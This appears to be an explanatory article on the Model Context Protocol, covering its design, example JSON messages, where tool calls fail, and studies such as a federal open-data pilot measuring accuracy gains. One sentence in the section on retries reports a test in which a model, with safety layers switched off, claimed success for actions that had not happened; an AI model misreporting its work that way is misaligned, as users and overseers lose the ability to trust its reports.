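# Giving Language Models Tools through the Model Context Protocol, and Testing Whether It Makes Them More Reliable

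## Language models, tools and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for how applications discover and use tools and data sources on a language model's behalf. With MCP, a chat assistant can query a company's database, and a coding assistant can read a live website's error log. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the protocol in November 2024, and most large AI products have since adopted it. Published results on whether these connections make a model's work more reliable are mixed, with large gains in looking up official data and losses on some exam and coding datasets.

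### What a model can and cannot do alone

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. This training enables it to translate, write working code, reason through many steps and draw on broad general knowledge. It also leaves gaps that ordinary office questions expose. Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an assistant how many of October's orders have not yet shipped.

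The model's training ended before October, so it lacks the current facts. Even a newly trained model would lack them, because the orders are in the shop's private database. The manager could paste the whole order list into the chat, but the model would then have to count several thousand rows by generating text, and it can easily make mistakes, whereas a database would count exactly. If the manager also wants to send the warehouse a reminder, the model can draft the message but cannot send it. A model on its own produces text, as *Explaining MCP* (Rijo, 2026) notes, and MCP serves the application around it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), identifies the main problem as isolation from data, which holds back even the most sophisticated models.

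The manager's question is a structured task because its answer has a fixed form, a whole number, and anyone with access to the database can check it. Looking up an official statistic and writing code that must pass a set of tests are also structured tasks, but giving advice on how to run the warehouse better is not.

The assistant needs a tool here, meaning an operation outside the model that the model can request by name with arguments. The shop's programmer might write one called "count_orders" that takes a month and a shipping status. The model only writes a request for "count_orders" with the arguments "October" and "unshipped". The scaffolding, which is the software around the model that sends it text, then carries out the call and returns the result to the model.

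To make that request, the model first needs a description of the tool. A tool schema is the machine-readable entry that gives a tool's name, purpose and parameters, and all the schemas shown to the model at once make up its tool catalogue. The catalogue takes up space in the context window, the text a model can read at one time, along with the manager's question and every tool result. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

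### From research prototypes to a shared protocol

Researchers had language models calling tools well before anyone wrote a protocol for it. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) prompted a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as a Wikipedia search, reading each result before choosing the next step. This method was better than reasoning alone at checking factual claims, but slightly worse at answering questions that require combining several facts. *Toolformer* (Schick et al., 2023) instead trained a model to call tools. The model inserted trial calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. The researchers kept only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model further on those.

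In June 2023, OpenAI turned the idea into a product feature called function calling. A developer describes a function to the model, the model returns the function's name and arguments in a machine-readable form, and the developer's code runs the function. This gave developers a clean request from the model, but they still had to write the code that carried out the request afresh for each application and each service.

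That leftover work led to MCP. David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, was tired of copying code back and forth between the Claude desktop application and a code editor, according to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025). In the summer of 2024 he pitched an open protocol to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, and the two spent the next few months building it, as Soria Parra and Delimarsky recount in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026). They modeled it on the Language Server Protocol, which had solved a similar problem for code editors. Before that protocol, every editor needed its own support for every programming language.

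Anthropic calls this the M×N problem. If M applications each need to reach N data sources, and every pair needs its own connector, developers have to write M×N connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each source implements the protocol once, for a total of M+N implementations. Five applications and twenty sources would need 25 implementations instead of 100 connectors.

The arithmetic slightly overstates the protocol's benefit. A programmer writing a server for the shop's database still has to handle that database's logins, permissions and oddities, which no standard removes. In *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, which announced a revision that made each request self-contained, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization. Still, the programmer does this work only once, and any application that supports MCP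 can then use the server.

### Host, client and server

The Model Context Protocol documentation names three participants. The host is the AI application, that is, the scaffolding. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates through the protocol, whether it runs on the user's own machine or a remote one. An MCP client is the part of the application that exchanges protocol messages with a server. The host creates a separate client for each server it connects to, so if the manager's chat application uses both an order server and an email server, it runs two clients. Older texts can be confusing because Anthropic's launch announcement used "MCP client" for the whole application.

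Servers can offer three kinds of thing, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) separates them by who controls their use:

- Tools are functions that the model can choose to call, such as "count_orders".
- Resources are data that the application attaches and manages. The shop's server might supply a description of the database's tables, so that the model has the correct column names.
- Prompts are templates that the user picks, for instance a menu entry for the weekly report on late orders.

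Most of the evidence on reliability concerns tools, because there the model itself has to choose well.

### What MCP is not

MCP and function calling usually work together, though people often treat them as rivals. Function calling covers the exchange in which the model makes a request to the scaffolding, and MCP covers the exchange between the scaffolding and the program that can fulfil that request. When the manager asks about October, the model may well use function calling to request "count_orders", and the host then passes that request to the order server through MCP. A developer with one application and one database can connect the function directly, without MCP.

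Retrieval-augmented generation is a different technique, named by Patrick Lewis and colleagues in 2020. The application searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. In the basic form, the search runs on every question and the model doesn't control it. This works well for a question about the shop's returns policy, which a single paragraph can answer. It works poorly for the October question, because the manager wants a count over all the relevant order records and a search might return only fifty. Retrieval also can't send an email. Retrieval and tool use can overlap, because a server may offer document search as a tool.

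A command line is a text interface for running programs by typing commands. Scaffolding can give the model one general tool that runs any command the model writes. The model can then use any program already on the machine, without a server or a separate schema for each operation. An MCP server instead offers a list of named operations. Developers disagree about how often command-line access makes an MCP server unnecessary.

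The model itself does not change in any of these arrangements. Model Context Protocol (2026) compares the standard to a USB-C port. The comparison fits here too, since plugging a disk into a laptop does not improve the processor. According to the documentation, MCP handles the exchange of context and does not specify how an application uses its model. After the shop connects its order server, the same model has access to one more source of facts. If the model queries September by mistake, or counts cancelled orders as unshipped, the database will return an accurate result for the wrong query.

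Anthropic has acknowledged part of this gap. According to its *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), tool names and descriptions describe what a server can do but not how to handle particular cases. To address this, Anthropic now lets a server publish "skills" alongside its tools, a feature in public beta since November 24, 2026. Skills are written guidance that Claude loads only when a task calls for it. The shop's programmer could use one to explain that cancelled orders do not count, but the model still has to read that text and can misapply it.

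### Adoption, and what the tools do

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, the payments company Block and OpenAI founded the Agentic AI Foundation, with Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers. Its board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers keep control of the protocol's technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). By the time of the donation, products that supported MCP included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and Visual Studio Code (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The maintainers have since moved to two releases of the specification a year, with the next due on March 30, 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026).

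Developers build clients and servers with software development kits. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 90 million downloads of these kits in November 2025 and more than 700 million in the thirty days to November 23, 2026. Downloads are a weak measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same package again whenever they set up a new machine. Counts of tool calls would be better, and a few companies have released some. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level. The January level has not been published, and one user request often sets off several calls.

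*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a survey from the UK AI Security Institute, is the best source on what all these tools do. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub and a public registry called Smithery for servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Filtering the 73,338 candidates left 19,388 genuine servers with 177,436 tools in total. A language model then sorted each tool by its direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. Fourteen human experts each checked a hundred tools and agreed with the model's label 81 percent of the time.

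| Kind of tool | Example in the shop | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Count the unshipped orders | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Forecast next month's backlog | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Email the warehouse | 36% | 65% |

Half of the tools developers publish only read data, but tools that can change things account for nearly two thirds of downloads, up from 27 percent at the start of the period. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. Software work accounts for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together account for 18 percent of the tools and about 5 percent of server downloads. Stein also found that the share of new servers with traces of AI assistance rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent by February 2026.

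The download column is only a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and had to assume that one installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it. The records also leave out connectors built into chat applications and servers that companies keep private, so an order server like the shop's would not appear. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Even so, a move towards tools that act makes mistakes more serious, because the manager can question a wrong count but nobody can recall an email already sent to the warehouse.

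### Two meanings of "reliable"

The protocol's popularity is not evidence that tool calls succeed, and the Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges that its usage figures cannot show where calls fail. Anthropic's launch announcement promised a "more reliable way" to give AI systems the data they need, but it was describing the connection to that data. People who ask whether a tool makes a model more reliable usually want to know whether the finished work is more accurate and consistent.

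Accuracy is the share of tasks done correctly, each tried once or averaged over several tries. Consistency is whether the same task is done correctly every time someone repeats it. Suppose two assistants each score 80 percent on a hundred questions about the shop's orders. One always gets the same eighty right and the other twenty wrong, while the second has an 80 percent chance of getting each question right on every try. If each question is asked five times, the first assistant answers eighty of them correctly on all five tries. For the second, if the tries are independent, the chance of five correct answers is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 percent, so it would answer only about thirty-three questions correctly on all five tries. An assistant that gives the same wrong count every Monday is predictable, but it is not consistent in this sense.

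A tool can affect the two differently. The order database returns the same count for the same query as long as the orders have not changed, so the answers no longer vary because the model is guessing a number. But the model still has to write the query, and if it includes cancelled orders on some days and not on others, the answers will still vary.

To learn what a tool contributes, a tester can run a paired comparison, giving the same model the same tasks with and without the tool and comparing the results task by task. Suppose the assistant answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the order server and 75 with it. The model might have gained 15 correct answers and lost none, or gained 25 and lost 10 that it got right without the server. The averages are the same in both cases, so the tester needs the task-by-task results to tell them apart.

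## What happens when a model calls a tool

*Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, by Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, explains a tool call using the question "What percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018?" The answer is in PLACES, a set of local health estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). PLACES is one of two federal datasets for which they built MCP servers as fellows at the US General Services Administration (GSA).

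The fellows tested their server in August 2025, under an earlier revision of the protocol. The messages below adapt their example to the July 28, 2026 specification.

### From the question to the answer

The client first needs the server's tool catalogue, so it sends a request called `tools/list`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/list",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
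      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "data-assistant", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

JSON is a text format that pairs names with values, and JSON-RPC is a convention for sending requests in it. The `id` lets the client match each reply to its request. The `_meta` block gives the protocol version, the client's name and the optional features the client supports. This client supports "elicitation", which means it can show the user a form. Every request must include this block, but the later examples leave it out to save space.

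The server replies with its catalogue, which here holds a single tool schema:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "get_cdc_places_data",
      "description": "Fetches data from the CDC PLACES dataset",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "year": { "type": "integer" },
          "measure_id": { "type": "string" },
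          "geography": { "type": "string" },
          "location": { "type": "string" }
        },
        "required": ["year", "measure_id", "geography", "location"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

Mendoza and colleagues list the year, the measure and the geographic level as the tool's parameters. A working query must also name the county, so the schema above adds `location`.

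The scaffolding puts the schema into the context window along with the user's question. The model cannot see the server's code or the data behind it. From a name, one line of description and four parameters, it has to judge whether this tool can answer a question about dentists. If it decides to use the tool, it writes a request, which the client sends as a `tools/call`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
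  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_cdc_places_data",
    "arguments": {
      "year": 2018,
      "measure_id": "DENTIST",
      "geography": "county",
      "location": "Worcester County, MA"
    }
  }
}
```

The host can show this call to the user before it runs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

The server then turns the arguments into a query to CDC's own data service, a step that doesn't involve MCP. Whoever writes the server needs to know that CDC labels each release of PLACES by its year of publication, and that most of the data in it are two years older. The dental figures for 2018 are in the 2020 release, which uses 2018 survey data for 23 measures and 2017 data for four others, according to CDC (2020). A server that treats 2018 as the release year will look in the wrong place. In the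 fellows' tests, chat models without a server made the same mistake, typically trying the 2022 release when the question was about 2022.

The server then wraps the row it finds in a result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Dental visits, Worcester County, MA, 2018: XX.X% (crude)"
    }],
    "structuredContent": {
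      "year": 2018,
      "location": "Worcester County, MA",
      "measure": "Visits to dentist or dental clinic",
      "value_type": "Crude prevalence",
      "value_percent": "XX.X"
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

XX.X stands for the county's figure, which Mendoza and colleagues do not give. A real row also includes confidence limits. In Hugging Face's *PLACES*, a copy of CDC data, the 2018 dental entry for the town of Flaxton, North Dakota, has a crude rate of 64.7 percent and confidence limits of 59.2 and 69.2. The limits matter because PLACES figures are estimates from a statistical model. If the server drops them, as in the example above, the language model cannot report them.

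Finally, the scaffolding adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. The model writes that XX.X percent of adults in Worcester County visited a dentist in 2018. Ideally, it adds that this is a CDC estimate and a crude rate, meaning it is not adjusted for the population's age.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

Under earlier revisions, the client and server had to exchange opening messages before the first request, and this handshake created a session. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that this was fragile because a dropped connection lost the session and the client had to start again. Sessions also worked poorly for large services, which run many copies of the same server to share the traffic, because each client depended on the one copy that held its session.

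The new revision removes both the handshake and the session. Each request carries its own `_meta` block, so any copy of the server can handle it. If the copy that supplied the catalogue crashes before the Worcester call arrives, another can take the call. A client can optionally send a `server/discover` request to learn a server's features in advance. For calls over the web, the method and the tool's name also appear in the headers, the lines before the message body. Soria Parra and Delimarsky point out that a company's gateway can therefore count or block calls to one tool without reading the body.

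The Worcester question needs only one call, but some tasks need the server to keep information between calls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes the replacement for sessions, in which the server creates an explicit handle and later calls pass it back as an ordinary argument. In the specification's example, a tool called `create_basket` returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes it whenever it adds an item to the shopping basket. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another, but the model now has to copy it correctly. The specification advises servers to return a readable error when a handle is unknown or has expired, so that the model can create a new one.

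Catalogues can now carry caching hints. In the reply above, `ttlMs` lets the client reuse the list for five minutes (300,000 milliseconds), and `cacheScope` marks the list as the same for all users. Reusing the list saves a request and leaves one fewer step that can fail when a user asks a question. However, the model may still see a tool for up to five minutes after the server has dropped it. The official Python kit's default is zero milliseconds, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, so many servers will gain nothing until someone changes the setting. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) does not require hints on tool results.

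The last change concerns calls that the server cannot complete without more information. Maryland has a Worcester County too. If the user leaves out the state, the server can request it instead of guessing:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "which_state": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
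          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Worcester County in which state?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "state": { "type": "string" } },
            "required": ["state"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "eyJ5ZWFyIjoyMDE4fQ=="
  }
}
```

The client shows the user a form and then sends the whole call again, with a new `id` and two additions to its parameters:

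```json
"inputResponses": {
  "which_state": { "action": "accept", "content": { "state": "MA" } }
},
"requestState": "eyJ5ZWFyIjoyMDE4fQ=="
```

The client returns `requestState` unchanged, so a different copy of the server can continue where the first one stopped. In earlier revisions, a server that asked the user a question needed a connection that stayed open until the user answered.

### What the protocol guarantees

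When the client and server both follow the specification, the client can discover which tools exist, send a call that the server can parse, and tell a finished result from an error or a request for more input. If a tool's schema also describes its output, the server must return data that match the description. These rules cover only the form of the messages. A client could use the output description to reject a percentage sent as a word, but this check would not catch a well-formed number for the wrong Worcester County.

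The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not guarantee that the model picks the right tool, supplies the right arguments or reads the result correctly, or that the data are true. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, add that MCP does not settle who has the authority to carry out an action, or how to validate a request before it changes anything. Their claim about validation is a little too strong, since the MCP specification requires servers to validate all inputs and control access. But the specification leaves each developer to decide what those checks should be.

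Even good checks miss some errors. Sohail and Haider ran a model inside a business application with some of their safety layers switched off. Twice the model changed the wrong record, and the remaining checks allowed the change because the user had permission and the request was well formed. A mistaken lookup for Worcester County, Maryland, would pass a server's checks for the same reason.

### Where a call can fail

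Mendoza and colleagues argue that testers must verify each stage separately: the choice of tool, the parameters, the returned data and the model's interpretation. The table adds two stages, the catalogue and the server's own query, and lists the trace each failure leaves in the message log.

| Step | What can go wrong | What appears in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | The server is unreachable, or the client has an outdated list | A timeout, or an error code |
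| 1. Choice of tool | The model answers from memory or picks an unsuitable tool | No `tools/call`, or a normal call to the wrong tool |
| 2. Arguments | The model sends an invalid code, or a valid but wrong year or county | `isError: true` for the invalid code; nothing unusual for the wrong year or county |
| 3. Server's query | CDC's service is down, or the server queries the wrong release | `isError: true` for the outage; the wrong release may appear only in the server's own log |
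| 4. Returned data | The result is empty, incomplete or too large | Often `isError: false`, with few or no rows |
| 5. Written answer | The model misreads or ignores the result | Normal messages, but an answer that does not match them |

A call to a tool that does not exist produces error code −32602. Model Context Protocol (2026) also lists −32022 for an unsupported protocol version and −32021 for a client that lacks a feature the server requires, such as showing a form. These are protocol errors, which concern the request itself. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page for TypeScript developers, describes them as errors that the model never sees. According to the specification, however, a client may pass them to the model, although recovery is less likely.

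A tool execution error is different because it arrives as a result with `isError: true`, and clients should give it to the model. The measure code in the Worcester call shows why this is useful. The fellows' illustration uses DENTIST, whereas Glama's *cdc_places_health*, the listing for another developer's PLACES server, uses DENTAL. If a model sends DENTIST to a server that accepts only DENTAL, the server can return this:

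```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Unknown measure_id DENTIST. For dental visits, use DENTAL."
  }],
  "isError": true
}
```

The model can correct the code and call the tool again. The specification's older wording didn't make clear which kind of error a bad argument should cause, so some servers hid this feedback from the model. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* proposed the rule that the specification now follows.

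An empty result is harder to interpret. The CDC survey asks about dental visits only every other year, so CDC's *PLACES* (2023) uses 2020 data for dental visits and 2021 data for most other measures. A query for dental visits in 2021 may therefore return no row even though nothing has broken. The model might tell the user that no figure exists, query 2020 instead and say so, or report the 2020 figure as if it were for 2021. The log would show the same first call in all three cases.

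Results can also be too large. In the fellows' tests, the Claude desktop application seemed to limit a tool result to about one megabyte, so a request for every census tract in a state could exceed the limit, while a request for one county would not.

At the last step, the model can misreport correct data. PLACES often gives both a crude rate and an age-adjusted rate. The adjusted rate allows fairer comparison between places with older and younger residents. In West Lafayette, Indiana, a university town, the crude rate of adults lacking social support in 2022 was 26.5 percent, and the adjusted rate was 22.3 percent. A model that swaps the two is wrong by about four percentage points, and no error code appears.

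Failures of the service are visible. When the fellows tested their second server, for federal spending data, the only fully incorrect answer to a question within its scope occurred because a government endpoint was down. To find silent errors, someone has to compare the question, the arguments, the result and the answer.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose each of the five numbered steps in the table succeeds 95 percent of the time. This is a round number for illustration, and it leaves out the catalogue, which the client usually has already. The whole call succeeds only if all five steps do:

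0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If a task needs three such calls in a row, there are fifteen steps:

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

So a system would fail on more than half of its three-call tasks even though every part looks dependable. For a single call to succeed 95 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99 percent of the time. For all three calls to succeed that often, each step would have to succeed about 99.7 percent of the time.

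The multiplication assumes that the steps fail independently, and often they don't. A model that confuses the release year with the data year will probably do so in all three calls, which concentrates its failures in fewer tasks. If the three calls always succeeded or failed together, the success rate for three would be the same as for one, 77 percent. Failures can also be spread over more tasks than independence predicts. But even if no two fell on the same task, fifteen steps that each fail 5 percent of the time would spoil 75 percent of tasks, and the other 25 percent would succeed.

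Error messages and retries can raise these figures considerably. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds at first, *v* the share of its failures that produce a usable error message, and *r* the chance that a retry then succeeds. With one retry, the step's success rate becomes:

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *v* × *r*

If every failure is visible and a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, this gives 0.95 + 0.05 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.9975. But most failures that produce error messages occur in the arguments and the server's query. The middle row of this table assumes that all failures at those two steps are visible and that failures at other steps are not.

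| Where one retry is possible | One call | Three calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 77% | 46% |
| Arguments and server's query | 85% | 62% |
| All five steps | 99% | 96% |

Even if every error in the arguments and the query were fixed, a single call would succeed at most about 86 percent of the time, because the other three steps would each still fail silently 5 percent of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.86).

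The figures for retries are also optimistic because they assume the second attempt is independent of the first. A model that receives only "request failed" may well send the same wrong code again. Sohail and Haider found some evidence that informative errors help. Their system completed 23 of 25 tasks with all its safety layers on and 17 with layers switched off. Specific validation messages led the model to the right outcome in fewer turns, while with layers off it sometimes retried after generic errors or reported a success that had not happened. The test was small and removed several safeguards at once, so the error messages may explain only part of the difference.

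Retrying is safe for the Worcester question, since reading a number twice changes nothing. It is riskier for tools that take actions. If the online shop's email server times out after sending the reminder, a retry sends the warehouse a second one.

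## Deciding whether a task needs an external resource

Every tool call adds steps that can fail, so a developer should first check whether the model can do the task well without one. Running the same questions three times is usually enough to find out, and it also helps show whether a poor score comes from missing data, faulty reasoning or a faulty tool.

### The three runs

The tester collects a few dozen real questions, checks the right answers by hand, and puts the questions to one model in three ways:

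1. The model works alone, with only what its users already have.
2. The model gets the correct data, pasted into its prompt.
3. The model gets the tool and has to fetch the data itself.

If users already have web search, the first run should include it. The data pasted into the second run should look like what the tool would return. For the Worcester County question, that means CDC's row for dental visits in 2018, with its column names. Pasting a sentence that states the answer would make the task too easy.

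Suppose the online shop's assistant is tested on 100 questions about orders. It answers 10 correctly on its own, 90 with the right rows pasted in, and 70 with the order server. Having the right data raises the score by 80 points, but the model loses 20 of them when it has to fetch the data itself. A better server might recover those 20. It would do little for the last 10 questions, which the model gets wrong even when given the right rows.

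| Alone | Data pasted in | With the tool | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | Missing data, which the tool supplies |
| Low | High | Low | A faulty tool, or a model that uses it badly |
| Low | Low | Low | Faulty reasoning |
| Low | Low | High | A calculation too long to do as text |
| High | High | High | None, so the tool is unnecessary |
| High | High | Low | The tool itself, which distracts or misleads the model |

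Before blaming the model's reasoning, the tester should check whether the pasted data lacks a row or the reference answer is wrong. The model may also make mistakes in long calculations, such as counting a long list of pasted orders. If it answers correctly once the tester pastes in the finished count, miscounting caused the error.

A model can fail because it lacks data, even when that data is on public web pages. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tests models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists from Wikipedia tables, such as an artist's nominations for a particular award. Answering from memory and without extended reasoning, the best model scored below 37 percent on a measure that penalizes both missing and invented items. Every model scored much higher when given the source page.

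If the model reasons badly, its score stays low in the second run. In *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long logs of dated entries, the best system given perfect context reached only 41 percent on counterfactual questions and 33 percent on questions with time constraints. Small models can also fail to find an answer in a passage that contains it. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave a model with 7 billion parameters passages containing the answers to questions it had missed on its own. The model got 14.6 percent of them right, or about 21 percent with more lenient marking.

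Scores can drop between the second and third runs because the search missed a needed page or because the model misused the pages it was given. *VELD-QA* (2026), a set of questions about visual evidence in long documents, separates these causes. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 35 to 39 points lower when the search missed a needed page than when they were given the correct pages, but only 2 to 4 points lower when the search found every needed page. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 26 points even when the search found every needed page. In 87 percent of the errors that the two Gemini models tested made under that condition, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Better search would therefore help the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, while Gemini 2.5 Flash would need either fewer surplus pages or replacement by a model that reads pages more accurately.

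Extra material can also spoil the second run. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 64.2 when given only the question and 53.7 when also given a full set of documents, some of them irrelevant. The tester should therefore paste in only what the question requires.

A model given a whole archive has to find the right page as well as reason from it. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the company Databricks, has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. Leading models of early 2026 scored below 5 percent from memory and below 12 percent with the web, while agents with the full archive averaged 34.1 percent. The models clearly lacked data at first, but agents with the archive still got about two thirds of the answers wrong. Converting the documents to a cleaner format raised scores by about a sixth, so some of the remaining errors came from the state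 of the data. To separate search errors from reasoning errors, a tester would also need to run the agents with only the right pages.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, extended this kind of test to seven runs. One keeps the whole calling procedure but replaces the tool's results with an empty placeholder, and another has the tool return the correct answer. On school mathematics problems padded with distracting text, GPT-4.1 mini scored 91 percent alone, 49 percent with the placeholder and 77 percent with a working calculator. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the drop from 91 to 49 percent to the calling procedure. That probably overstates the procedure's effect, because the placeholder is also a broken tool, and its useless replies may mislead the model in ways that a working calculator would not.

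### The federal data pilot

The General Services Administration fellows who built the PLACES server ran something close to this diagnostic in July and August 2025. Their other dataset, USAspending, combines records of federal contracts, grants and loans from more than 400 government sources. Mendoza and colleagues wrote three kinds of question:

- Retrieval questions ask for a specific value, such as the share of residents of Wayne County, Michigan, who experienced food insecurity in 2022.
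- Methodology questions ask how the dataset works, such as how PLACES defines short sleep (less than seven hours a night).
- Interpretation questions ask for a comparison or a judgment, such as whether Brooks County or Cameron County has more diabetes. The reference answer is that the confidence intervals are too wide to show a meaningful difference.

In the first round, the fellows asked the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and Gemini (2.5 Flash) 18 questions about PLACES and 22 about USAspending. They asked each model every question ten times, always in a new chat.

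| Dataset and model | Retrieval | Methodology | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLACES, ChatGPT | 73% of answers wrong | 93% correct | Mostly wrong answers |
| PLACES, Gemini | 63% of trials declined | 88% correct | Mostly declined |
| USAspending, both | 0% correct | 100% correct | No substantive answers |

The fellows reported that the two models' retrieval accuracy for PLACES was 2.1 percent. Both models could search the web, but the two data portals load their figures with JavaScript, which the fellows believe the models' web tools did not run. Explanations of methodology are in ordinary documents that the models could find or had already learned from.

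The second round used ChatGPT alone, with six retrieval questions per dataset and seven prompt conditions.

| Prompt conditions | What ChatGPT received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The question alone; with a request for sources; with a request to cite and justify sources; or with the dataset's name | 4.2% correct |
| 5 and 6 | A request to write the query for the data service, without or with a link to its documentation | 17% valid queries |
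| 7 | The data service's response, pasted in | 100% correct |

The fellows do not report the counts, but the percentages are consistent with 2 of 48, 4 of 24 and 12 of 12 prompts. Better wording barely helped, but supplying the data solved the problem. The fellows conclude that models interpret structured data accurately and that retrieval is the bottleneck. The claim about retrieval is well supported, but the claim about interpretation goes too far. This round contained no interpretation questions, such as whether two counties differ, which are harder than reading a value from a response.

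In the third round, the fellows switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it with and without their MCP servers. They wrote ten new PLACES questions, of which four asked for single values, three compared data points and three compared many places in a region. Without the server, Claude gave instructions for finding the data instead of answers. With it, Claude answered all ten correctly in every trial. The fellows report ten trials per question in their description of the method, but five in their chart for PLACES.

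The fellows reused the 22 questions for USAspending. Their server covered only some of the data service's more than 100 endpoints, but these were enough for 19 of the questions. Without the server, Claude got 15 of the 22 wrong and did best on methodology. With it, Claude answered 17 of the 19 covered questions correctly. Of the other two, one failed because of the endpoint outage and one was only partly right. The fellows do not break down the scores with the server by kind of question, so its effect on interpretation questions is unclear.

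The fellows also gave one USAspending question to an AI agent that operates a web browser. The agent took more than 16 minutes, applied the wrong filters and gave a wrong answer, while the MCP server returned the right one in about a minute. This was a single trial, but it shows why a comparison with "the model alone" should also include whatever alternative users might realistically choose.

### Where "18% to 95%" comes from

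The fellows' headline result is that MCP servers raised accuracy from 18 to 95 percent. They never define these figures, but a plain average of the two datasets in the third round reproduces both:

| Claude Sonnet 4 | PLACES | USAspending, covered questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the servers | 0 of 10 (0%) | 7 of 19 (37%) | 18% |
| With the servers | 10 of 10 (100%) | 17 of 19 (89.5%) | 95% |

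This calculation assumes that all seven of Claude's correct USAspending answers without the server were to covered questions. If every question counts equally, accuracy rises from 24 to 93 percent. If the three uncovered questions are included, and Claude is assumed to have got none of them right with or without a server, it rises from 22 to 84 percent. The improvement is large by any of these measures, but the 95 percent applies only to questions the servers covered.

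The news site FedScoop compared the 95 percent with the first round's 0 and 2.1 percent, which came from different models and partly from different questions. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) write in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* that accuracy improved "by 95%", but it rose by 77 percentage points, to a little over five times the starting level.

The diagnosis is also incomplete because ChatGPT received the pasted data and Claude received the servers, so no single model completed all three runs. The panels are also small enough that one USAspending question is worth more than five points. The difference between ten out of ten and zero is clear without a significance test, but panels this small cannot show whether a server is 90 or 99 percent accurate.

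At least one reference answer also looks wrong. For the Florida county with the most adults with depression, the fellows list Bradford County with 5,110 and Putnam County with an age-adjusted 14,934. Their asthma figures imply that Miami-Dade County has about 2.1 million adults, so it would exceed both unless fewer than 1 percent of its adults had depression. The error probably made little difference to the first round, in which the models answered few interpretation questions correctly, but it could have led to a correct answer being marked wrong.

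The main finding still holds despite these problems. The models could explain the datasets but could not retrieve values from them, and they succeeded once they were given the data.

### The balance of fixed and broken answers

A tool can correct some answers and spoil others. Let *p* be the share of questions that the model gets right alone, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the tool fixes, and *b* the share of its right answers that the tool breaks. With the tool, the model keeps *p*(1 − *b*) of its right answers and gains (1 − *p*)*c* new ones. Subtracting the original *p* gives the change in accuracy:

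(1 − *p*)*c* − *pb*

The table uses illustrative values, *c* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, to show how the same tool can help one set of questions and harm another.

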